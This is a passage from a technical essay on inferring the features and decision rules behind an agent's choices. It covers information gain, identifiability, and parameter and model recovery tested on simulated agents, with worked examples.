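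They also shuffled the products' positions and randomly altered their prices, ratings, reviews and tags in 500 layouts for each type of product. In a real shop, better products may tend to appear near the top, so an agent that chose only by quality would seem to be influenced by position. In the shuffled layouts, GPT-4.1 was 2.8 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. It strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Strong position effects remained when the agents received a plain list of products with no images, so page layout can't be the whole explanation.

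The decision rule needs as much thought as the features. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that price affected agents' choices much more when the products had equal ratings, and suggests that the agents use a hierarchical rule in which price becomes the main consideration once ratings are equal. But a weighted sum can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's choices between two products follow a logistic model, with a weight of 4 on the better rating and 2 on the lower price. The agent picks the better-rated product 99.8% of the time if it is cheaper and 88% of the time if it is more expensive, a difference of only 12 percentage points. When the ratings are equal, the agent picks the cheaper product 88% of the time and the more expensive one 12% of the time, a difference of 76 points. A better test would offer one product with a slightly higher rating and another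 with a far lower price. Under a strict hierarchy, the agent would still choose the higher-rated product.

Wilson and Collins advise analysts to include rival candidates that have a real chance of being right, and to put as much effort into fitting them as into fitting the favourite. One of their candidates for the slot-machine player presses buttons at random, perhaps with a bias towards one. An agent choosing between coloured shapes could likewise just prefer the object on the left.

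### How much one trial is worth

Suppose the colour-or-shape agent picks the object favoured by the feature it uses with probability 0.9. On a conflict trial, picking the red cube over the blue ball has probability 0.9 under "colour" and 0.1 under "shape", so that choice multiplies the odds in favour of "colour" by 9. Picking the ball divides them by 9. On a congruent trial, the red ball has probability 0.9 under both candidates, so neither choice changes the odds.

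Factors multiply from trial to trial, so it is easier to add their logarithms. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72. Choosing the cube is worth $\ln 9$, or 2.20 nats. If the agent really follows colour, 90% of conflict trials add this amount and 10% subtract it, which gives an average of

$$0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}.$$

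Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires $\ln 20$, or 3.00 nats, of evidence, which takes about 2 conflict trials. If only 5% of trials are conflicts, the average falls to 0.088 nats per trial and the analyst needs about 34 trials, and if none are conflicts, the analyst can't reach those odds with any number of trials.

These are averages, and an individual run can take longer. Suppose the analyst stops as soon as the odds pass 20 to 1 in either direction. Two conflict trials point the same way 82% of the time, which gives odds of 81 to 1. Otherwise they cancel and the analyst has to start again. On average, the analyst will need 2.4 conflict trials and will reach the wrong answer in one experiment out of 82.

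The analyst also needs to estimate the noise level. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this for their maze agents by testing one with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. With 0.8 in place of 0.9, a conflict trial yields 0.83 nats and the analyst needs about 4 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that, in the original version of the maze, shrinking the image for the network made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so an agent could have favoured the gem partly because it was easier to see. They redrew both objects before running their own conflict tests.

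### Expected information gain

Before a trial, the analyst doesn't know which candidate is right or what the agent will do. Expected information gain measures how much the trial should reduce the analyst's uncertainty, averaged over both. If $M$ is the unknown candidate, $x$ the trial and $y$ the agent's choice, it is

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(M) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(M \mid y, x)\big],$$

where $H = -\sum p \ln p$ is the entropy of the analyst's probabilities. With two equally likely candidates, $H$ starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. After a conflict trial the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, whichever object the agent picked, and $H$ is 0.33. The expected gain is therefore 0.37 nats, while for a congruent trial it is zero.

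This information gain is smaller than 1.76 nats because it measures the reduction in uncertainty, not the change in log odds. Each conflict trial adds 1.76 nats to the log odds on average, however many the analyst has already run. But the information gain can never exceed the remaining uncertainty, so after one conflict trial, the next has an expected gain of only 0.15 nats.

*Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) notes that expected information gain equals the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown. It can therefore be calculated as the uncertainty about the agent's choice minus the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew the right candidate. This means an unpredictable choice may not be informative. If an agent must choose between two identical red balls, nobody can predict which it will take, but every candidate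 assigns each ball a 50% chance, so the choice doesn't help tell the candidates apart.

In practice the noise level is often unknown too. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, choose experiments by the joint gain about the form of the model and its parameters, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \underbrace{I(y; M)}_{\text{which model}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid M)}_{\text{its parameters}}.$$

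Suppose the colour-or-shape agent follows its feature either 90% or 60% of the time, and the analyst considers the two rates equally likely. A congruent trial is then expected to give 0.06 nats of information, all about the noise. A conflict trial is expected to give the same 0.06 nats about the noise, plus 0.13 about the feature. If the analyst knew the rate was 90%, a conflict trial would give 0.37 nats about the feature.

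The analyst can repeat this calculation after every choice and run whichever trial now has the highest expected gain. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes an adaptive method of this type that can also account for costs, so it doesn't pick an expensive trial for a small gain in information.

All these calculations depend on the list of candidates. If the list for the maze agents that had learned to reach a yellow line contains only "goes for yellow" and "goes for lines", a choice between a red line and a green line has an expected gain of zero, because both candidates predict no preference. Yet this test helped Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the agents' choices to colour channels, because on a black background about half the agents preferred red and the rest preferred green. If the candidates were "red channel" and "green channel", the same trial would be as informative as any conflict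 trial.

### Blending and switching

An agent that uses both colour and shape can blend them, weighing both on every trial, or switch between them, following colour throughout some episodes and shape throughout others.

Suppose the blending agent gives each feature a weight of 1.1 in the logistic model used earlier for this agent. The weights add up to 2.2 on congruent trials and cancel on conflict trials. Suppose also that the switching agent uses each feature in half its episodes and follows the current one 90% of the time. If that feature doesn't distinguish the objects, the agent chooses at random.

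| What the analyst measures | Blending | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the red ball on congruent trials | 90% | 90% |
| Picks the red cube on conflict trials | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the round object when both are red | 75% | 70% |
| Follows the same feature on two conflict trials in one episode | 50% | 82% |

The switching and blending agents have the same averages on congruent and conflict trials. Trials with two red objects would separate them, but reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take nearly 500 of these trials. Running several conflict trials in the same episode is much quicker. With two per episode, the analyst needs 11 to 14 episodes, and if the agent is switching, a single episode with ten conflict trials yields about 3 nats of evidence. But this works only if the agent keeps to one feature for a while. If it picks a feature at random before each trial, its consecutive choices are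 as unrelated as those of the blending agent, and only the trials with two red objects can distinguish the two.

The analyst may not know when the switches happen. Researchers who study mice handle this with a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is always in one of a few unobserved states and moves between them with fixed probabilities. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes a version in which each state is a separate decision rule with its own weights for the stimulus, recent choices and recent rewards. Adding states never worsens such a model's best fit to the existing data, so *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* chose the number of states by how well the model predicted sessions left out of the fitting.

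### Inferring a blind spot from errors

When the analyst knows the right action in every situation, an agent's mistakes can indicate which features it fails to represent. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, treat each combination of missing features $b$ and noise level $\eta$ as a candidate. An agent that can't perceive a feature fills in some value for it, then takes the best action for the situation it assumes it is in, except for a fraction $\eta$ of random actions. By Bayes' rule,

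$$P(b, \eta \mid D) \propto P(b)\,P(\eta) \prod_i \sum_{s} P(s \mid s_i, b)\, \pi^*(a_i \mid s, \eta),$$

where $D$ is the record of the agent's behaviour, $s_i$ is the true situation, $s$ is the one the agent assumes, $a_i$ is its action and $\pi^*$ is the best policy with noise added.

The pattern of an agent's errors distinguishes a blind spot from carelessness. Suppose an agent should approach green objects and avoid red ones, and it makes 9 mistakes in 10 trials with red objects but only 1 in 10 with green ones. A colour-blind agent that assumes everything is green, and slips 10% of the time, is about 1,600 times as likely to produce this record as an agent that sees colour but acts at random (a log-likelihood difference of 7.4 nats). If the analyst had seen only the trials with red objects, an agent that sees colour but usually does the opposite of what it should would have fitted the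 record just as well as the colour-blind one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated a colour-blind agent of this kind on a 10-by-10 grid, with 10% random actions. After 100 observations, their method assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent perceived an object's position but not its colour. It was much less accurate about the rate of random actions, giving 40% as the most likely value. Estimating this rate was still worthwhile, because when they fixed it at 1% and tested an agent that acted randomly 30% of the time, the method explained the random actions by adding blind spots that didn't exist.

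They also estimated what the agent assumed about the colour it couldn't see, and got about 80% for green. They acknowledge that the agent may have weighed both possibilities every time, or assumed green eight times out of ten and red the other two. Their method can't tell these apart, for the same reason that single-trial averages can't distinguish blending from switching.

### A simple learner that looks like a planner

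So far the decision rule has been simple and only the features have been in doubt. When the rule is also in doubt, a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other. The clearest example is the two-step task, which psychologists use to test whether someone plans ahead or just repeats what has worked.

In the original version, as *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it, the participant first chooses between options A and B. A leads to place *a* 70% of the time and to place *b* otherwise, and B does the reverse. The participant then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly during the experiment.

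The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a planner values both places at 0.5, chooses A, lands at *b* through a rare transition and gets a reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, its value for *b* rises to 0.75. If the common transition has a probability of 0.8, A is now worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, and B is worth 0.70, so the planner will probably switch to B. A simple learner that ignores the transitions credits A with the reward and will probably choose A again. Researchers therefore took it as a sign of planning if a reward made people more likely to repeat their choice after a common transition but more likely to change it after a rare one.

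Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated two agents that show this sign without predicting where their actions will lead. The reduced task had no second choice. One place gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

- The "reward-as-cue" agent learns separate values for A and B depending on where the last trial ended and whether it brought a reward. It comes to choose A after a reward at *a* or a failure at *b*, and B otherwise.
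- The "latent-state" agent estimates which place is currently the good one. If it was undecided, a reward at *b* raises the probability that *b* is the good place to 0.8. It then chooses B because that is its fixed response when *b* seems good.

The analyst can tell the first agent from a planner by also looking at earlier trials, since only the last trial affects its choice. The second agent still looks very like a planner in that analysis, and it earned rewards just as often. Akam and colleagues could tell it from a planner by fitting both models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas people usually do about 200 trials. People are also given instructions that explain how the task works, which makes planning a more plausible explanation for their choices than for those of an animal or an AI agent trained on the task for a long time.

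In the reduced task, the usual analysis also found the sign of planning even in the simplest learner. When this learner's values for A and B are far apart, it chooses the better option more often and is more likely to repeat its choice. The better option is more often followed by a reward after a common transition, or no reward after a rare one. These outcomes therefore tended to precede a repeated choice without causing it. Akam and colleagues removed the false sign by adding a term to the analysis for whether the learner had chosen the better option.

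The choices are evidence of planning if the analyst assumes that the agent represents only the options and places in the experimenter's description. But if the analyst assumes instead that the agent doesn't plan, the same choices are evidence that it also represents which place is currently good. A claim about the agent's features is therefore only as strong as the reasons for believing the assumptions about its algorithm, and vice versa.

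Occasionally reversing the transitions, as Akam and colleagues suggested, can make the imitation harder, because A starts leading mostly to *b*. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task with these reversals. After a reversal, an agent that always responds to rewards at *a* by choosing A will go to the wrong place 80% of the time if the common transition has a probability of 0.8, while a planner that relearns the transitions will switch to B. An imitator could still succeed with a table of four responses, one for each combination of good place and direction of transition. But it would have to keep track of where its actions lead, which is much of what people mean by a world model.

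### Factors that appear only as a product

Sometimes no single situation can separate two quantities but a set of related situations can do part of the job. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a test of this that they call an observability switch. Language-model agents act as scientists in a simulated universe, where they watch two bodies move and try to work out the law of force. Each body has a hidden charge, and the charges contribute a force

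$$F = \beta s_1 s_2\, \frac{1 - \cos(\gamma r)}{r^2},$$

where $r$ is the distance between the bodies. With the switch in one position, the agents see only one pair of charges. Charges of 1 and 1 then produce exactly the same motion as charges of 2 and 0.5, and the product $\beta s_1 s_2$ is just a constant. With the switch in the other position, the agents see a family of systems that obey the same law with different charges. The strength of the force now varies between systems, which no single constant can explain, so there is evidence of a hidden property.

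The family still doesn't determine the charges themselves. If $\beta s_1 s_2$ is 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 in three systems, $\beta$ could be 0.02 and the products of the charges 1, 2 and 3, or $\beta$ could be 0.005 and the products 4, 8 and 12. Only the ratios of these products between systems are fixed, unless someone knows one of the charges independently.

In all eight runs with the family, the agents inferred that a hidden property existed, compared with one of eight runs with a single pair. Shetty and Braga-Neto warn against reading much into this difference. The agents in the family runs were also told that the bodies differed in an unobserved property, and they had extra fitting tools. The main test for discovering the property required at least two different products of charges, so the single-pair runs could not pass it, and their one success came under a looser test. Runs also shared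 a memory of criteria from earlier runs, so the eight were not fully independent. The mathematical result doesn't depend on any of this, but the experiment is poor evidence that the agents would have discovered the hidden property unprompted.

The same reasoning applies to the agent that opens a box with log odds $\beta q w$, where $q$ is its probability of finding food, $w$ the value of the food and $\beta$ its consistency. Suppose the log odds are 2 for one box and 1 for another. If the food and the agent's consistency are the same for both boxes, the agent considers food twice as likely in the first box, but the analyst can't tell whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.1. The analyst can find out by adding a glass box with the same food in plain view, for which $q$ is 1. If the log odds for that box are 4, then $\beta w$ is 4 and the other two probabilities are 0.5 and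 0.25.

Shetty and Braga-Neto's software checks for such problems by calculating how a slight change in each parameter affects each prediction. If changing some combination of parameters leaves every prediction the same, the software reports that combination and checks whether any experiment of the same kind could reveal the change. In one of their examples, a drug is taken by mouth, and its concentration in the blood depends on the fraction absorbed divided by the volume it spreads through. Taking four times as many blood samples doesn't separate the two, but injecting the drug does, because all of it then enters the blood.

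### Logs, chosen queries and chosen environments

Logs of ordinary behaviour are the easiest evidence to collect, and they show what the agent does in the situations it normally meets. But the experimenter doesn't control how often they include conflict trials, where the candidate features predict different behaviour. If one trial in 1,000 is a conflict, finding out whether the agent uses colour or shape takes about 1,700 trials instead of 2. If no episode has more than one conflict trial, even a very long log is poor evidence about whether the agent blends the two features or switches between them.

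An analyst who can choose the queries avoids most of this problem. Shetty and Braga-Neto compared ways of picking one further experiment on 62 simulated systems, each under two observation schemes. The median error in the fitted parameters was 0.0088 when the experiment was chosen at random and 0.0016 under the best rule. That rule picks the experiment with the smallest expected parameter error, and they also scored the results by parameter error, so the comparison favours it. No choice of experiment could determine the three constants of an electrical circuit, because they affect its behaviour only through two combinations.

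Some features always vary together in the agent's usual environment, so the analyst has to change the environment to tell them apart. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work which found that trained agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's position. Ordinary play barely distinguishes these agents from ones that watch the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the network were also misleading, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues therefore edited the game's memory so that the opponent stays still whenever the ball approaches the agent.

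A fall in score after such a change shows that the agent depended on something the change removed. It is weaker evidence of what the agent depended on, because an unfamiliar screen could also disrupt the network in other ways. Blüml and colleagues mostly used changes that make a game easier, and tested people on 15 of them, to rule out the possibility that the new version was simply harder. A more direct test of the Pong hypothesis would be to move the opponent's paddle away from the ball's height and see whether the agent's paddle follows the opponent's.

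Researchers can also use expected information gain to rank whole environments. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues did this in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) to find out whether simulated agents planned one, two or three steps ahead. In their task, an agent pays to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then picks a path through it. A tree with two levels had an expected gain of about zero, because all three kinds of agent behaved almost identically in it. Trees with five and six levels had the highest expected gains, at 0.50 and 0.52.

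The tree with the highest average accuracy is not always the best choice. In repeated simulations, the analyst identified the planning depth 72% of the time with a six-level tree and 69% with a five-level tree. But in a separate comparison, one pair of planning depths was almost impossible to tell apart with the six-level tree, while the five-level tree separated every pair. Accuracy for a single type of agent can also mislead. When Dubey and colleagues varied the agents' memory as well, which made six types, the method identified one type correctly every time with a two-level tree. It may well have given the same answer for every agent, since its overall accuracy with that tree was 17%, or one in six. This is more likely than their explanation, which is that small environments suit simple strategies.

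## Testing the method on simulated agents whose workings are known

Fitting candidate models to an agent's choices always produces a best-fitting model and a set of parameter values, even when they are wrong. With a trained network, the analyst usually has nothing to check them against. The analyst can first test the method by writing a simple agent that follows one of the candidate models, recording its choices in the planned experiment, and checking whether the analysis recovers that model and its parameter values. If the method fails this test, there is little reason to trust its results for a trained network.

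Parameter recovery checks whether fitting a model to its own simulated choices returns the parameter values the analyst put in. Model recovery checks whether comparing all the candidate models identifies the one that generated the data. The same simulations can be used for both.

1. Write down the experiment exactly as planned, including the number of trials and the payoffs.
2. Choose a range for each parameter. For a published model, use the range that earlier studies found. For a new one, make the range as wide as possible.
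3. Draw parameter values from these ranges, let the model make its choices in the simulated experiment, and save the choices and the true values. Do this at least 100 times for every candidate.
4. Fit every candidate to every data set, using the same code as for the real data.
5. For each model's fits to its own data, plot the estimated parameters against the true ones. Then count how often each candidate wins on the data from each model, and put the results in a table.
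6. Run the real experiment and fit the candidates to it. Then repeat steps 3 to 5 with parameter values close to the fitted ones.

The last step matters because recovery can work in one range of values and fail in another. Wilson and Collins warn against testing only the range where recovery works, since the real agent's values may fall outside it.

### Recovering the parameters of a simple learner

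Wilson and Collins demonstrate parameter recovery with the slot-machine player described earlier, which has a learning rate $\alpha$ and a consistency $\beta$. The player faces a two-armed bandit, choosing repeatedly between two machines with unknown payoffs. One machine pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. They simulated 1,000 players making 1,000 choices each, with $\alpha$ anywhere between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10.

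The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values overall, but those of $\beta$ were accurate mainly when its true value was between 1 and 10. About 46% of players drawn from that distribution have a $\beta$ outside this range, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were also worse for them.

A rough calculation explains the range. Suppose the player's values have settled at 0.8 and 0.2, a difference $d$ of 0.6, so that it picks the better machine with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$. After $T$ trials, the typical error in the estimate of $\beta$ is about

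$$\frac{1}{d\sqrt{T\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 1,000 trials, this gives the following errors.

| True β | Picks the better machine | Typical error in β | Error as a share of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.11 | 21% |
| 1 | 65% | 0.11 | 11% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 15 | 99.99% | 4.7 | 32% |

When $\beta$ is small, the player chooses nearly at random and even a small estimation error is large compared with $\beta$, while at large $\beta$ mistakes are too rare to measure, as the earlier example showed. The last row is too optimistic, because about 88% of players with a $\beta$ of 15 would make no mistakes in 1,000 trials. For those players, the fitted $\beta$ would rise to whatever maximum the analyst allows, so a cluster of estimates at that maximum is a warning sign.

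The learning rate is also hard to estimate at both extremes. Choices that barely depend on the values carry little information about how the values change. If the player settles on the better machine almost immediately, only the first few trials show any learning.

These are cases of practical non-identifiability, which an analyst can confirm by simulating a longer experiment. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, reducing it from 32% to 10% at a $\beta$ of 15 would take roughly 10,000 trials. If longer simulations don't help, the problem is probably structural, as it would be for the colour-or-shape agent on congruent trials alone. Finding this out in a simulation takes very little effort, and the analyst would then know to add conflict trials before testing the real agent.

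### Trade-offs between parameters

Two parameters can be hard to recover separately when a change in one makes up for a change in the other. Suppose one player has $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, and another has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. After a first win on the left machine, the log odds of choosing it again are $\alpha\beta = 0.5$ for both players, so both repeat the choice 62% of the time. After a second win, the probabilities are 72% and 68%. They differ clearly only after many wins, at 99% and 73%. A short sequence of choices therefore determines little more than the product of the two parameters.

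The trade-off shows up as a correlation between the estimates. If the simulated players' true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were unrelated but the estimates are negatively correlated, the correlation comes from the fitting. If an analyst fitted this model to 50 trained agents and found that fast learners chose less consistently, the fitting alone might explain the result.

The parameters of more complex models are often harder to recover. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, tested utility functions with one to nine parameters. The correlation between true and recovered values fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. The function that performed best in the model comparison had seven parameters and a correlation of 0.63, so the true values account for only about 40% of the variation in the estimates. Recovery varied by parameter,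 reaching 0.71 for envy. The model that best predicts choices may therefore give poor estimates of its parameters.

Fitting a model to a second measurement as well as to choices can help distinguish between mechanisms. When people learn which response goes with which picture, gradual learning and working memory both lead to the correct response, so a model fitted only to choices can mistake one for the other. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) found that a model of both choices and response times recovered parameters better than a model of choices alone, even though it had more parameters to estimate. An analyst studying a neural network whose response times are uninformative could use the log probabilities of its actions instead.

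### Bias

Estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. Their correlation with the true values doesn't detect this, because estimates that are always half the true value still correlate with it perfectly. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend plotting the estimates against the true values as well as calculating the correlation.

One of their examples is a learner that also prefers the left machine, as though that machine's value were higher by an amount $B$. They simulated such learners in ten blocks of 50 trials, with the better machine on the left in some blocks and on the right in others. Fitting the original model, which has no side preference, gave poor estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Adding $B$ to the fitted model made both estimates much more accurate, so it can be useful even to an analyst who has no interest in side preferences.

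Suppose $\beta$ is 5, $B$ is 0.3 and the values have settled at 0.8 and 0.2. The learner picks the better machine 98.9% of the time when it is on the left and 81.8% of the time when it is on the right. A model without a side preference gives the same probability in both positions, so it fits best at the average, 90.3%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 3.7 instead of the true 5. Collecting more data would make the analyst more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

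### Recovering the model

For model recovery, Wilson and Collins use five models of someone playing the two slot machines.

- **Model 1** presses buttons at random, possibly with a constant bias towards one machine.
- **Model 2** repeats a choice that paid out and switches after one that didn't, except on a fraction of trials when it chooses at random.
- **Model 3** is the value learner with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
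- **Model 4** is the choice kernel, the habit-like model from earlier, with its own learning rate and consistency.
- **Model 5** combines models 3 and 4 and so has four parameters.

They simulated 100 data sets from each model, fitted all five models to each one, and picked the winner by the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log \hat{L} + k \ln T,$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, $k$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of trials. The lowest score wins. The second term is a penalty for complexity. With 1,000 trials, each parameter adds 6.9 to the score. Model 5 can therefore beat model 3 only if its two additional parameters raise the log-likelihood by more than 6.9.

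The results go into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that could be chosen as the best fit. If recovery were perfect, each model would be the best fit for all of its own data sets and no others. In the first set of simulations, model 1 was the best fit for all of its own data sets, but model 5 was the best fit for only 30% of its own, and models 3, 4 and 5 were hard to tell apart.

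Noise was the main reason. The consistency parameters came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so 63% of the simulated value learners had a $\beta$ below 1. In model 5, at least one of the two consistency parameters was below 1 about 86% of the time, which left one of its components with little influence on the choices. The unchanging payoffs also favour model 1, because a noisy learner whose values have settled looks much like a random player with a constant bias.

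When Wilson and Collins added 1 to every consistency parameter, the five models became much easier to distinguish. The confusion matrix therefore depends on the simulated parameters as well as on the models. An analyst who simulated only agents that choose consistently could report excellent model recovery and then apply the method to a noisy agent for which it hardly works.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of $\ln T$. Using it would correctly attribute more of model 5's data sets to model 5, but would also wrongly attribute more of the simpler models' data sets to it. Wilson and Collins suggest trying another criterion when a confusion matrix shows many errors.

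### From the confusion matrix to the inversion matrix

The confusion matrix gives the probability that a model wins, given that it made the data. With a real agent, the analyst knows which model won and wants the probability that it made the data. Wilson and Collins put these probabilities in an inversion matrix, which they calculate with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{made by } X \mid Y \text{ wins}) = \frac{P(Y \text{ wins} \mid \text{made by } X)\,P(X)}{\sum_{Z} P(Y \text{ wins} \mid \text{made by } Z)\,P(Z)}.$$

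$P(X)$ is the probability that the analyst gives model $X$ before seeing the data. If all five models start out equally probable, $P(X)$ cancels, and the analyst only has to divide each entry in a column by the column's total.

The two matrices can give opposite impressions of a model. Model 1 always wins on its own data, but when it wins, the probability that it generated the data is only 54%. Model 5 wins on only 30% of its own data, but when it does win, the probability that it generated the data is 97%. The difference arises because Model 1 must also have won often on data from other models, which Model 5 rarely did.

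| Winner | Wins on its own 100 data sets | Wins on the other 400 | Probability that it made the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | about 85 | 100/185 = 54% |
| Model 5 | 30 | about 1 | 30/31 = 97% |

The method selects Model 1 by default whenever the choices are too noisy to justify a more complex explanation. Model 5 has a large penalty, so the method rarely selects it unless both of its components clearly affect the choices. The method may therefore select the simplest model only because the experiment was too short or the agent too noisy. If it selects a model that leaves out shape, for example, the analyst should check how often it would also select that model for an agent that uses shape a little.

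The probabilities also depend on $P(X)$. Suppose the analyst is studying an agent that earns good rewards, gives random play a prior probability of 5%, and divides the rest equally among the other models. A win for model 1 then gives it a probability of

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.2375 \times 0.85} \approx 0.20.$$

If model 5 had a prior probability of 1%, with the rest again divided equally among the other models, its probability after a win would be about 55%, not 97%.

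The number of simulations also limits the precision. The 97% figure depends on a single error in 400 data sets, and one error is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%. At that rate, the probability after a win for model 5 would be 84%. To justify high confidence in a winner, an analyst needs enough simulations to measure how often it wins by mistake.

### Models that are hard to tell apart

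Many candidate models overlap because one contains another as a special case. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) compared several models of people doing the two-step task described earlier. Its full model included all the learning rules of two simpler models, and the comparison often attributed data simulated from the full model to one of those two. The comparison correctly identified one unrelated model every time. It identified the others more often than the full model, but with only modest success. With 23 simulated data sets per model, even a perfect record is compatible with a true success rate of about 88%.

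Overlap does not explain every failure. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, Poschl (2025) simulated agents that choose between two options with changing payoffs and can seek hints about which is better. Under model 1, the agent's choices have a fixed level of consistency. Under model 2, the agent chooses less consistently when it is unsure which option is better. Under model 3, the agent seeks more hints and chooses less consistently when it infers that payoffs are changing quickly. The comparison recovered model 3 easily, with an AIC of 73 on its own data against 162 for the nearest rival. But model 1 won on the data from model 2, with an AIC of 10.1 against 17.4.

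The penalty for model 2's additional parameter explains only 2 of the 7.3 points. The rest comes from choices that Poschl left out of the fitting, which model 1 predicted better than model 2 did, even though model 2 had generated them. That shouldn't happen on average if the fitting works, especially as Poschl tried the true parameter values for model 2. A fault in the simulation or the fitting therefore seems more likely than a shortage of data. Wilson and Collins say from experience that poor parameter recovery is fairly likely to come from a bug, and finding bugs is one of the most useful things a recovery test can do.

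When candidates behave too similarly in an ordinary experiment to tell apart, trials chosen to make them disagree can separate them. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested this with neural networks as the candidates. The researchers used one instance of each network to calculate how different the two faces in each pair looked, then checked whether another instance of the same network matched these results better than any other candidate did. They identified the right network more often with faces chosen to make the networks disagree than with random faces, for all three kinds of face picture they tried.

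Using separate instances also makes this test harder than most. In an ordinary recovery test, one candidate can match the source exactly, whereas here the analyst has to recognise a type of network from an instance that differs in its details. No candidate will ever exactly match a real trained agent either.

### Agents with known beliefs and goals

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) tests a method that tries to infer both an agent's world model and its rewards. The tests use more complex agents, which have mistaken beliefs about the world but act sensibly given those beliefs.

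The agents play a game based on experiments with animals. A "firefly" blinks on the ground, and the agent has to travel to where it was and stop close enough to earn a reward. The agent controls its forward speed and turning but can't see its own position, so it has to estimate it from noisy observations of how the ground seems to move past. The analyst can see the agent's true position and its actions, but not its observations or beliefs.

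Let $\theta$ be the agent's internal parameters, which describe how it thinks the world works, how noisy its observations are and what it finds rewarding. The method has three stages.

1. Train a single neural network to play the game for any $\theta$. The network receives $\theta$ and the agent's current belief about its position as inputs, and learns the best action for an agent with those parameters.
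2. Starting from a guess at $\theta$, generate many possible sequences of what the agent could have observed, and calculate the beliefs that each sequence would have produced.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to make the sequences and the recorded actions more probable, then return to the second stage and repeat until $\theta$ stops changing.

The third stage looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ln O(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t;\theta) + \ln \pi(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)};\theta)\Big),$$

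where $s_t$ is the agent's true state, $a_t$ is its action, and $o_t^{(l)}$ and $b_t^{(l)}$ are its observation and belief in the $l$-th possible sequence. $O$ gives the probability of an observation and $\pi$ the probability of an action. Kwon and colleagues used 50 sequences at a time.

With 500 fireflies and 5 to 15 time steps for each, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. In the example of the agent opening a box, an analyst could not separate beliefs from goals with any amount of data. That was possible here because the method assumes that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it allows only a limited set of world models and rewards. The result shows that these assumptions are enough for this task, and that the search can find the answer from a realistic amount of data.

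The simulated agents belonged to the same family that the method searches and updated their beliefs by the rule it assumes, so testing on them doesn't show that the assumptions hold for an animal or for a network trained in some other way. If an agent reached the firefly by a simple habit and kept no estimate of its position, the method would still return a $\theta$ describing what the agent supposedly believed.

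### Simulating an agent without the effect

Recovery tests usually check whether the method detects a representation that the simulated agent has. Testing the method on agents that lack the representation is just as important, to see whether it detects one anyway.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models 52 people crossing a simulated road to measure how far ahead each person planned in different situations. The model learns one set of rewards and four policies, which explicitly add up the rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. A component called the router gives the probability $p(h \mid s)$ that the person is using planning depth $h$ in situation $s$.

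One of their measures is depth variability, the mutual information between the situation and the planning depth:

$$I(s;h) = H(\bar p(h)) - \mathbb{E}_s\big[H(p(h \mid s))\big],$$

where $\bar p(h)$ is the person's average probability of using each depth. If the probabilities are the same in every situation, both terms are equal and the measure is zero.

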